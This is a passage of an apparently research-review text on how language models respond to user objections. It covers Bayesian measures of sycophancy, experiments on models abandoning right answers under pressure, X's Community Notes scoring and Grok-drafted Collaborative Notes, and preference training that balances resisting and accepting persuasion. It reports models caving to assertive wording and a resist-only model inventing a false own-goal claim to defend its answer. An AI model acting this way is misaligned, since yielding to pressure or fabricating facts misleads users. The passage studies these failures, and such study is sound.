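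Tests of Grok models fit Mei and colleagues' impression that the chatbot on X shows little sycophancy. Grok 4.3 was the least likely of the eight models in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* to endorse a user's personal choice. Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate in *FIGS*, at 26.2%. Neither test used the public bot, whose instructions from X may change its behaviour considerably.

The results on checking suggest that a model in the station thread would be most vulnerable before P5 posts the archived page. Until then, it has no easy way to rule out "this week" or 2021, so an insistent P1 might succeed even without an argument. Afterwards, a model that can open the page can check quickly, and P1's repetition should have much less effect.

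If the model can see the whole thread, it faces a situation these experiments didn't test, because P1 and P4 push different answers, while the users in the experiments pushed one answer at a time. It is also unclear how a model would respond if ten people each posted one of the arguments that a SPINE user makes over ten turns. The reasons could be the same, but separate people may also provide independent evidence that those reasons are convincing.

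A claimed consensus is easier to test in a thread than in a private chat. If P1 writes that everyone here says "this week", the model can see that P4 and P5 don't. It can't check what P1's friends said, but it can ask P1 to have them reply and explain how they dated the photograph.

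## Experiments that separate evidence from social pressure

When a model changes its answer after an objection, the change alone doesn't show whether the objection contained good evidence or only applied pressure. SycEval, a widely used test, gives a model a scripted objection and records whether its answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated the test, nine of the 40 changes that a Gemini model flagged as sycophantic were valid corrections. To separate the two causes, researchers need either a standard for how far the evidence should move the model, or a comparison that changes the social setting but keeps the evidence the same.

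### Comparing a model with its own probabilities

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, take the standard from the model itself. They ask it how probable a claim X is (p), how probable a piece of evidence E would be if X were true (a), and how probable E would be if X were false (b). Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should assign to X once it has the evidence:

P* = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

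They compare this with the probability the model actually states, in three versions of the prompt. The first gives only the evidence. The second adds that a person with a common first name predicts X, and the third that the user predicts X. If the model states t in the second version and u in the third, the descriptive measure of sycophancy is the extra shift that the user causes:

ln(u/(1 − u)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

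The normative measure is the change in the model's typical error, where the mean runs over all cases:

√mean((P* − u)²) − √mean((P* − t)²)

Atwell and colleagues also calculate both measures with the evidence-only version in place of the second.

Suppose X is that the photograph of the flooded station was taken this week, and E is a report of heavy rain nearby this week. The model's stated values are p = 0.2, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, so P* = 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.50.

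| Who predicts "this week" | Probability the model states | Log odds | Distance from P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | −0.62 | 0.15 |
| A named stranger | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.10 |
| The user | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.02 |

The descriptive measure is 0.33, so the model is sycophantic, but the normative measure of −0.08 shows that its error fell. The error fell because the model had updated too little on the rain report and the user happened to push it in the right direction. If the model had updated too much and stated 0.60 for the stranger, a push to 0.68 would have raised its error from 0.10 to 0.18. Atwell and colleagues call the fall in error a compensatory distortion, because the model gets closer to the right value for the wrong reason.

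They tested models on predicting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral, and judging whether behaviour would be acceptable in a particular country. The evidence was the name of the country in the third task and a scenario written by GPT-5.1 in the other two. The table shows the results when each model stated each probability once.

| Model | Shift caused by a stranger | Extra shift caused by the user | Error with no opinion | Change in error when the user predicts X |
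|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.31 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.29 | +0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

All six models shifted further toward an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from a stranger. A shift of 1.16 would raise a probability from 50% to 76%, while a shift of 0.07 would raise it only to 52%. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.40 for the user, but about four fifths of that shift also occurred when the opinion came from a stranger. Without the stranger as a control, the whole shift would look like sycophancy.

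The normative results are harder to interpret. The models' probabilities were already inconsistent before anyone gave an opinion, and the user's opinion changed the error by much less than the amount already there. Error fell in most cases where a model had updated too little. It rose where a model had updated too far, but that was unavoidable because Atwell and colleagues selected cases in which the model was already above P* and the user moved it higher.

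A more serious problem is that P* accounts for the evidence but not the user's opinion. If the user in the example were as reliable as the repliers in the station thread, their opinion would have a likelihood ratio of 3, and the right probability would be 0.75. The model's 0.48 would then be much too low, even though it scores as nearly perfect on the normative measure. So this measure can't show whether a model gave in to a user or learned from them.

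The descriptive measure can also improve for the wrong reason. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to give its most consistent probabilities regardless of who had stated an opinion. The extra shift for users fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but this was partly because the model had started to follow strangers. The shift for strangers rose from about zero to 0.66.

Both measures also depend on models' reported confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that these reports are better understood as signs of commitment to an answer than as estimates of whether it is right. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities predict capable models' decisions, since a model can act consistently on a poor estimate.

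### Whether the user has a special influence

Shapira and colleagues found that four 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed a wrong answer more often when the user believed it than when the user attributed it to a friend or another person. Sources presented as trustworthy, such as lookup tools, influenced the models even more. When such a source and the user supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

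Ma and colleagues tested four small models and found that attributing evidence to the user made it less persuasive. They gave each model a passage that supported the right answer, either as a reference note or as something the user thought. Qwen3-8B corrected 53.7% of its wrong answers after the reference note but only 40.0% when the same passage began with "I think". The other three models also made fewer corrections when the passage was attributed to the user.

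These results could be explained by models trusting a reference more than a user, and a user more than a stranger. Trusting a reference more is sensible, but a user has no obvious advantage over the user's friend on a factual multiple-choice question, so trusting the user more looks like a bias. That bias doesn't necessarily come from a wish for approval, since models yielded about as often when the user wouldn't see the answer.

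### The same answers as an objection and side by side

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) changed how the model encounters an opinion rather than who holds it. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions with step-by-step reasoning, then paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. About half of the original answers were right, and whenever the original was wrong, the conflicting answer was right.

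In one condition, the model gave its answer and then received a conflicting answer, with supporting reasoning, in a follow-up message. In the second, a single prompt showed the model both answers and asked which was more accurate. Seven of the eight models adopted the conflicting answer more often when it came in a follow-up. The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, which abandoned 80.3% of its right answers after a follow-up and 43.4% when it compared the answers side by side. GPT-4o mini was the exception, abandoning 26.8% after a follow-up and 35.7% in the side-by-side comparison.

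The follow-ups also varied in wording and in how much reasoning they contained. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| How the model received the conflicting answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Follow-up with half of the reasoning removed | 34.3% | 51.9% |
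| Formal follow-up with only the answer | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Comparing the answers side by side reduced harmful revisions by 14 percentage points and beneficial ones by 11. This helps most when a model is usually right. By Lee's formula, objections like these would lower the accuracy of any model that starts above about 60% if they arrive as follow-ups. If the model judges both answers together, that threshold rises to about 64%. Side-by-side judging reduces the damage to an accurate model but doesn't prevent it.

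Adding reasons made the models more likely to accept the other answer, even when it was wrong. The share of right answers they abandoned rose from 16.4% with no reasoning to 45.2% with full reasoning. But the quality of the reasons may also have mattered. In a sample of 319 exchanges, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both sides' reasoning out of 25. When a model had changed its answer, the challenger's reasoning scored 0.89 points higher on average than the model's. When a model had kept its answer, its own reasoning scored 2.58 points higher. Some of the harmful revisions may therefore have been reasonable when the models made them.

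Yielding to casual wording is harder to justify. "The answer should be C" gives no reason, yet it overturned far more right answers than a full argument did. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual and assertive style. But the formal follow-ups also told the model to consider its earlier analysis before choosing, and the casual ones didn't. A model could also have read "should be" as an instruction to change the answer. The wording mattered, but the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from tone.

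The main comparison has a similar weakness. Putting the answers side by side removes the follow-up message, but it also changes the instructions and no longer presents one answer as the model's own earlier turn. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such details can matter. SycEval had reported that models gave in more often when the user objected before the model answered than when the objection came afterwards. But at the two mildest of SycEval's four levels of pressure, only the earlier objections named an alternative answer.

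Gupta and colleagues added the missing comparison, in which both objections named an answer. The earlier result reversed in three of five tests on small open models, which followed the user 14 to 33 percentage points less often when the objection came before their answer than when it came after. This supports Kim and Khashabi's view that a follow-up has extra force, but Qwen3-4B didn't show the reversal in either of its two tests. Even moving the formatting instruction from the objection to the question raised the rate of caving by 19.0 points in one model and lowered it by 7.8 in another.

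### Stubborn and too easily moved

A model that can see its first answer during a follow-up might defend that answer or doubt it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that both happen. The researchers asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again after giving them advice from a fictional second language model. The researchers chose the adviser's answer and its stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the model's first answer, opposed it, or contained no answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx".

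Where they could, the researchers measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate how far the advice should have moved it. If a model has confidence p in its answer and an adviser with accuracy q disagrees, its new confidence should be:

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q)

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time gives the opposite answer, the model should lower its confidence to about 63% (0.24/0.38) and keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. When Gemma 3 12B's first answer was hidden from it, it switched far too readily.

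| Stated accuracy of opposing advice | Confidence below which an ideal Bayesian switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the most striking because an adviser who is right half the time on a question with two options provides no evidence. On average, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice and 1.10 times as far after agreeing advice. The ratios for GPT-4o were 2.44 and 1.08. The prompt also said that the adviser had trained on the same data as the model, so their errors would probably be related. Agreement should therefore have received less weight than the researchers' calculation gave it.

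Showing Gemma its first answer had the opposite effect. When the answer was visible and the advice contained nothing, Gemma never changed its answer, and its confidence ended up 0.21 too high. Opposing advice changed only 39.2% of its answers when the first answer was visible, compared with 85.0% when it was hidden.

These two biases can hide each other because they push confidence in opposite directions. In the example above, confidence should fall by 17 percentage points, to 63%. Gemma's overreaction to opposition would lower its confidence by about twice that much, but seeing its own answer would raise it by about 21 points. It would end at roughly 67%, close to the ideal.

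GPT-4o shows both faults more clearly. When it could see its first answer and received no advice, it changed only 0.7% of its answers, and its confidence was 0.14 too high. When an adviser disagreed, it changed 83.8% of them, and its confidence in the original answer was 0.25 too low. A model that behaved this way in public would be too sure of its post until someone objected, then give that first objection too much weight.

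Seeing an answer made Gemma less likely to change it only when the answer was presented as its own. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when no answer was visible (31.3%). On an easy task of picking the even number, the researchers replaced Gemma's right answer with a wrong one, and Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw.

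In this experiment, the model had no reasoning of its own to remember, so seeing its answer gave it no new information. In a public thread, a model may have searched or reasoned at length before posting, and its next instance may see only the post. That instance could then reasonably give the post some extra trust, because the post summarises the earlier work.

The opposing answer was presented as a language model's, so sycophancy toward the user can't easily explain the overreaction. A contradictory answer had too much influence on its own, as in the tests that removed the speaker from the prompt. But the experiment doesn't show how models treat real people, whose accuracy is rarely known.

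Shapira and colleagues' experiment is a partial replication on four 2026 models. The researchers told the models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models adopted its wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. This confirms that newer models respond to reliability in the right direction, but the researchers didn't compare the changes with Bayes' rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models respond by the right amount. The experiment also didn't test whether hiding a model's first answer changes how it responds to opposition.

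### Judging all the replies together

Kim and Khashabi suggest that a user who wants to correct a model should start a new session and ask it to compare the two answers. In a public thread, the software could do this automatically by collecting the objections and giving them to a new instance together, instead of letting the model answer each person in turn. This would also stop the model from giving in to P1 and then to P4 in separate branches of the station thread.

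The new instance should see the original answer, but not as its own. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that removing the label would reduce its attachment to that answer. Hiding the answer altogether would be risky, because Gemma was most easily moved by opposing advice when it couldn't see what it had said. The prompt could instead list each candidate date with the evidence for it:

| Candidate | Evidence in the thread |
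|---|---|
| 2019 | The original estimate; an archived 2019 page that shows the photograph |
| 2021 | One person's claim to have been there |
| This week | One claim without a reason, which two people repeated |

This list leaves out P6's insult and any assertive wording but keeps each claim's source, which the model needs to judge the claim's reliability. It also groups replies by answer, because showing them all together is not enough if the model still reads them as a series of objections. Hu and Qu's models saw six answers at once and still abandoned many right answers when the group was evenly split. The software could also shuffle the list and query the model more than once, since the order of options can affect its choice.

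Whoever writes the list can still bias the result. If the model that gave the answer 2019 also summarises the objections, it may describe its own evidence more favourably. A short summary can also lose information in a user's tone, such as real uncertainty. A model that judges answers side by side may also correct fewer of its mistakes, as happened in Kim and Khashabi's experiment.

That result comes from tests with one challenger and two answers at a time, so it doesn't establish that the method works with several users. A direct test would give models the same set of conflicting replies in three forms: one at a time, all in one message, and as a list of candidate answers. It would need cases where the original answer was right, cases where an objector was right, and cases where the replies didn't settle the question. Researchers could then see whether judging the replies together prevents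 more harmful revisions than beneficial ones.

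## Collaborative Notes, where an AI revises its text under feedback from many raters

X already uses Grok to draft some Community Notes, the short corrections it shows under posts, and to revise each one in response to objections from many people. X calls these Collaborative Notes. Anyone can read Grok's replies in threads immediately, but ordinary readers see a draft note only after enough volunteer contributors have approved it.

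### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Contributors rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch. An early version required 84% of a note's ratings to be favourable, so a large enough group from one political side could get a note approved.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which looks for notes that are more popular than their raters' viewpoints would predict. If 1 stands for helpful and 0 for not helpful, the model predicts the rating that contributor u gives note n as:

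μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily contributors rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this contributor is. The viewpoints of the contributor and the note are fᵤ and fₙ, and their product is positive when both lean the same way. The note's score is iₙ, its appeal after the model accounts for the other terms. In the 2022 version, a note appeared publicly if its score was at least 0.40 and counted as rejected by contributors if its score was −0.08 or lower. Notes with scores between those thresholds needed more ratings.

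The software infers contributors' viewpoints from their ratings alone, and the viewpoints it finds mostly match the political left and right. It chooses the values that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each mean, rater or note term, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. The software therefore credits a note with broad appeal only when viewpoints can't explain its ratings.

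Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater term is zero, and each contributor's viewpoint is either −1 or +1. The table shows the scores of three invented notes.

| Note | Helpful ratings from side −1 | Helpful ratings from side +1 | Helpful ratings overall | Score | Appears publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.30 | No |
| B | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.50 | Yes |
| C | 20 of 20 | No ratings | 100% | 0.13 | No |

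A simple majority rule would reverse the ranking of these notes. When both sides have rated a note, its score is close to the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.2. Note A's average is 50%, so it scores about 0.3, and more supporters from the same side would hardly raise it. Note C's ratings could reflect either broad appeal or a shared viewpoint, and the unequal penalties make the software attribute most of them to viewpoint. With equal penalties, note C would score about 0.40.

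The 2022 version also filtered contributors. After a first round of scoring, it dropped those whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with other low scorers. It then scored the notes again using the remaining ratings, roughly half of the total. Only ratings made before a note had a public result counted towards a contributor's record, so nobody could improve their record by copying results. However, the filter also removes people who are often right when the consensus is wrong.

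In a survey that Wojcik and colleagues ran in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The figure was 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Republicans rated the model's choices about 10 percentage points more helpful than those of simpler methods, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

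### How a Collaborative Note changes

A Collaborative Note begins when a contributor asks for a note on a post. At the launch on 5 February 2026, only "top writers", whose own notes have often proved helpful, could start one, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). X later halved the writing score required to start one on an English-language post. Other contributors can rate the AI's draft or suggest changes. X says the system reviews this input, "then decides whether the new version is a meaningful improvement".

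*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in more detail. The system first gathers the post, its comments, any images or video, and existing notes. The AI assesses whether the post is accurate, checks sources and writes a draft. Automatic checks reject drafts that are spam, are not in English, have an unusual style or seem likely to be inaccurate. The system tries up to ten times before giving up.

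The scoring model can run once contributors have given at least five ratings. The system readily replaces a note that contributors have rejected, but it sets a very high bar for changing one they have approved, unless the note turns out to be inaccurate. Before publishing a new version, it checks whether the story has changed, decides whether to use any of the suggestions, and drops the revision if it is minor or redundant. Contributors find out whether the system used their suggestions. A note's status locks after two weeks without changes.

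This design has advantages over a chatbot that answers each objector in turn. The AI can consider conflicting suggestions together, and it needs stronger reasons to change a text that people with different viewpoints have already approved. Contributors also decide whether its text becomes public, so the AI can't publish a text just because it has convinced itself the text is right. But contributors rate a new version only after the system has replaced the old one, so the AI alone decides whether a revision is worth making.

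Facebook, Instagram and Threads avoid the problem by not allowing revisions. Contributors can delete a note but can't edit it after submission, according to Meta's *Community Notes* page.

### Which suggestions the AI adopts

De and colleagues collected every Collaborative Note up to 5 May 2026. The collection contains 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Written suggestions made up only about 5% of this feedback. Two of the researchers developed categories from a sample of suggestions, and GPT-5.5 then sorted the rest. Its labels for each suggestion's purpose agreed well with those of both researchers (kappas of 0.78 and 0.85).

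| Purpose of the suggestion | Share of suggestions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge a claim in the note | 40.1% | The full clip shows that she was talking about something else |
| Judge whether the post needs a note, or comment on policy | 21.4% | "Note not needed" |
| Add or request context | 15.7% | Explain the difference between net worth and cash |
| Criticise a source | 7.3% | Wikipedia is not reliable enough |
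| Express a personal opinion | 6.7% | An accusation that the note defends a criminal |
| Object to the use of AI | 4.8% | Stop writing notes with AI |
| Edit the wording or layout | 4.1% | Put the sources on a new line |

To find out which suggestions the AI had used, De and colleagues gave a Grok model the old version, the new version and one suggestion at a time. Their prompt came from X's own published code and tells the model to answer "no" if in doubt. By this test, the AI adopted 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of edits. Factual corrections and added context were also among the suggestions it was most likely to adopt. It rarely adopted policy judgments, and adopted only 4% of objections to AI and 1.2% of personal opinions.

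Most of this looks sensible. A criticism of a source gives the AI something to check, unlike an accusation. The AI also adopted suggestions more often when they were concrete or contained verifiable details. Of all suggestions, 48.8% had no verifiable details.

The low adoption of policy judgments is less clearly a success. A contributor who writes "note not needed" may have recognised that the post is a joke, which is a good reason to withdraw the note even though the comment contains no evidence. A system that can only revise the text has no good way to act on this objection. The same problem can arise in a thread, where the best response to a correction may be to say that the original question didn't need an answer.

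De and colleagues didn't check the suggestions against the facts, so these adoption rates don't show how many good suggestions the AI rejected or how many false ones it adopted. Measuring this would require something like the harmful and beneficial revision rates from the persuasion experiments.

### Whether the revisions help

On average, a note's last version and its highest-scoring version both scored significantly better than its first. Notes with seven or more versions improved more than those with two or three. Few notes improved steadily, though, and many scores rose and fell between versions.

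Some of this improvement would occur even if the revisions did nothing, because the best of several noisy scores will usually be higher than the first. The comparison with the last version avoids that problem, but it can still overstate the improvement. The system is more likely to replace a note with bad ratings, and if the first few raters were unusually harsh, the next version would tend to score better by chance. De and colleagues also had no comparison group in which the AI rewrote notes without seeing suggestions.

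De and colleagues then compared the score gains that followed different kinds of adopted suggestions. Adopting a challenge to the note's main claim was associated with a gain of 0.085, after accounting for the previous score and the number of suggestions. They emphasise this result, but the gains for policy comments (0.086) and edits (0.081) were about the same size. The evidence was statistically strongest for challenges, but that doesn't mean challenges helped more. Including a link or other verifiable details in a suggestion made no clear difference to the gain.

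Gains were 0.037 larger after suggestions from people who had rated many notes and 0.034 smaller after suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints. Someone with extreme views may push the text towards wording that the other side dislikes.

All these estimates come from 285 revisions in which the AI had adopted a suggestion and both versions had a score. If each post had one series of versions, there were about 8,500 revisions, so the estimates cover about 3% of them. The estimates also measure what raters liked, so a challenge that introduced a popular mistake could raise a note's score too.

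### Why few of these notes appear

Only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached the public, compared with 9.0% of notes that people wrote alone and 14.1% of those that other AI systems wrote. Collaborative Notes did worse on every topic De and colleagues examined. A shortage of ratings explains at least part of the gap, but revising under feedback could also produce bad notes.

The median Collaborative Note had five raters, even counting everyone who rated any of its versions. The median was 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme, reports that a note needs about 10 ratings in practice to appear. At least half of Collaborative Notes therefore had almost no chance of appearing, however good they were.

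Having few ratings also lowers a note's score, because the penalty that pulls the score towards zero stays the same size while each new rating adds evidence that can outweigh it. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that the text of Collaborative Notes is worse.

Revision makes the shortage worse because each new version is a separate note that needs its own ratings. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth. A model that keeps improving its text can therefore lose the approval it had gathered. Collaborative Notes that reached a verdict also took longer to do so than other notes, so more people may have seen the misleading post before the correction appeared.

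De and colleagues speculate that some contributors dislike working on AI notes or feel obliged to write suggestions. Dislike of AI can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary AI notes attract more raters and do well. The posts may also be harder cases or less widely seen. For 76.5% of the posts, nobody had proposed any other kind of note, so the comparison partly reflects what each kind of note is about. A Collaborative Note may therefore be the only correction a post gets.

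The people who take part have given an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rate other notes, and their viewpoints are more polarised. The AI is therefore revising its text mainly for a small group of committed users.

One remedy De and colleagues propose is to carry ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how opinion changed. Suppose 20 people rated the first version and eight of them also rated the second. If four of the eight found the first version helpful and six found the second helpful, their approval rose by 25 percentage points. The system could then assume a similar rise among the other 12. This would save ratings, but the people who return may not be typical. X tells contributors when it has used their suggestions, and those contributors have a reason to come back and approve the new version.

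### AI writers that work alone

Since September 2025, X has also let outside developers connect AI writers to Community Notes. These writers propose complete notes, and human contributors rate them in the usual way. A new writer must pass automatic tests on 50 notes, which check whether each note has working links, avoids abusive language, and addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. X then limits how many notes the writer can submit, and raises the limit if contributors find its notes helpful.

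*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street Institute, examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. The study also argues against regulating such systems. It found that 24 active AI accounts had written 31,464 of the notes. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that had received a final verdict, contributors approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. AI notes also needed fewer ratings, about 304 per note shown, compared with 908 for human notes.

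These comparisons partly reflect the choice of posts. People can write notes on any post, while AI writers at that time received only posts that enough users had flagged. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, reduced this problem by comparing notes from their own AI writer with human notes on the same posts. Human notes appeared more often, reversing the earlier result.

| Study | AI notes that appeared | Human notes that appeared | Posts compared |
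|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% | All posts with notes |
| De and colleagues | 14.1% | 9.0% | All posts with notes since the first Collaborative Note |
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% | Posts that their AI writer had chosen |

However, where a post had both AI and human notes, two thirds of the human notes had come first. Human notes had also collected more ratings. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 versus 0.18). When someone rated both kinds on the same post and preferred one, it was the AI note 54.4% of the time. This is better evidence that AI notes can appeal across viewpoints, but the advantage is much smaller than R Street's figures suggest.

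Both studies found that AI writers sometimes add notes to posts that don't need them. "Note not needed" was the most common reason contributors gave for rating R Street's AI notes badly, at 50.6%, compared with 42.4% for human notes. In one case, the AI writer correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. AI writers may be better at finding a relevant fact than at recognising when nobody has made a factual claim.

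By June 2026, X's own Community Writer, which uses Grok models, had become the largest of these systems, writing 52% of the notes that appeared that month. It also responds to ratings, but mainly by withdrawing notes. If a separate model predicts with high confidence that a note will fail, the Community Writer can delete it after only three or four ratings. This saves contributors' time but gives the first few raters a lot of power.

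The Community Writer also drafts a revision one hour and three hours after posting a note that contributors haven't yet approved. In June it drafted revisions for 35,993 posts, but its filters rejected nearly all of them. It submitted revisions for only 1,363 posts, 78 of which ended up with a note that appeared. A revision has to add a claim, strengthen the argument or sources, or be shorter or more accurate, so most of the drafts evidently improved little on the original note. A chatbot that posts a new answer after every objection has no comparable filter.

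### Whether agreement across viewpoints is a guide to truth

The scoring model measures whether people with different viewpoints find a note helpful, but they can agree on something false. One side can also reject something true. Wojcik and colleagues recognise that large groups may approve of misleading notes that fit their existing beliefs. Their survey doesn't rule this out, because it shows that the chosen notes made people less likely to believe the posts, and a persuasive false note could do the same to a true post.

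Agreement across viewpoints is evidence that a note is accurate, though it doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a note helps one political side, and people on that side approve of it 90% of the time whether or not it is accurate. People on the other side approve 60% of the time if it is accurate and 20% if it isn't. An approval from the first group then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and an approval from the second has a ratio of 3. Sixteen approvals from the first group therefore provide no evidence of accuracy, while two independent approvals from the second multiply the odds that the note is accurate by 9.

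Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Good sources on vaccines are easy to find, so accuracy may be lower for breaking news or altered photographs. In Li and Bakker's test, the AI writer had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content, which often takes special tools to detect.

Defenders can also say that leaving a note unpublished doesn't declare it false. Wojcik and colleagues deliberately accepted that the model would miss some good notes in order to show fewer bad ones. But only 10.9% of proposed notes are visible on X, according to Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*. R Street found that a further filter blocks notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised, even when most raters approve. Only 5.7% of human notes on politics appeared. A model that used the same rule to decide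 what to say would fail to answer many questions that have a clear answer.

The filter is also weaker when both sides make the same mistake. Political viewpoint probably has little to do with whether someone believes the flooded station photograph was taken this week. If P1, P2 and P3 included people from both ends of politics, the scoring model would treat their agreement as broad even if two of them had copied the third.

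AI writers could make shared mistakes more common. Indicator warned in May 2026 that a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers was gaining control over the notes' content. X's Keith Coleman replied that the growing number of AI notes shows that people clearly value them. But their popularity doesn't show whether their errors are independent. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes cited a post by Grok, and Grok cites Community Notes in its replies. Raters on both sides may therefore check a Grok-written note against a source that also came from Grok.

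A model replying in a thread would also have trouble applying the filter. It would need each person's ratings of many earlier notes, but most people on X have never rated one, and the public data don't show which accounts belong to the raters. X could match raters to accounts for its own chatbot, but people might then rate notes strategically to gain influence over its answers. The chatbot could more easily apply the rule for revisions, by comparing a proposed new answer with the old one and posting the new one only if it corrects a mistake or adds something useful.

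## Training and instructing models to resist bad corrections and accept good ones

X's software filters revisions to a Collaborative Note after the AI has written them. Developers can also use training or written instructions to try to change how a model responds to objections.

If every conversation in a training set has a user wrongly disputing a right answer, a model can score perfectly by never changing its answer, so the training never rewards it for considering what the user wrote. The same problem arises if the user is always right, because the model can score perfectly by always giving in. When the set contains equal numbers of both kinds of conversation, either strategy succeeds only half the time, and the model has to use something in the conversation to do better.

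Two research teams built training sets that mix bad corrections with good ones. Both used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model's weights to make the better of two replies to the same conversation more likely relative to the worse one.

### Persuasion-Balanced Training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, took their training examples from debates about trivia questions between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models first answer separately, because otherwise the second tends to copy the first. They then take turns to persuade and respond. The persuader writes one reply for each of three instructions (use logic, appeal to emotion or establish credibility), and the responder writes one for each of two (be receptive or be resistant), so the conversation branches. A branch ends when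 the models agree or after four turns.

Each reply earns one point if its answer is right, plus the scores of all the replies that directly follow it:

s(reply) = correct(reply) + Σ s(next replies)

Suppose a model responds to a wrong claim with "I disagree" but gives no answer of its own, and two later replies on that branch are right. Its reply scores 2. If giving in would have led to no right answers, giving in scores 0, so the training favours disagreeing. A reply can therefore earn credit for leading the discussion to the right answer without stating it.

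The researchers kept only pairs of replies that really disagreed. In most pairs the better reply resisted, so they discarded some of those pairs to balance the set. They first trained models to imitate the better replies, then trained them with DPO. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Misinformation adopted | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
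|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1%, then 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2%, then 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9%, then 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2%, then 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

After resist-only training, the model adopted little misinformation and rarely changed its answers when challenged, but it also corrected very few mistakes in a test where half of the objections were right (last two columns). The first two tests don't measure this because they never offer the model a valid correction. Some resist-only training runs also produced a model that refused to answer questions at all, which lowered its accuracy before anyone objected.

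In one example of this stubbornness, the question was who besides Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final, and the other debater correctly named Martin Peters. To keep its answer, the resist-only model invented the claim that the goal was really an own goal by the German player Helmut Haller. In a public thread, that would be a new false claim for people to correct. The model with balanced training admitted its mistake and named Peters.

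By Lee's formula, objections like those in the balanced test would raise a model's accuracy if it started below about 57% without balanced training, or below 78% with it. The gains were less even for Mistral-7B, which kept more of its right answers after balanced training (53.0%, up from 25.3%) but corrected fewer of its mistakes (59.2%, down from 65.6%).

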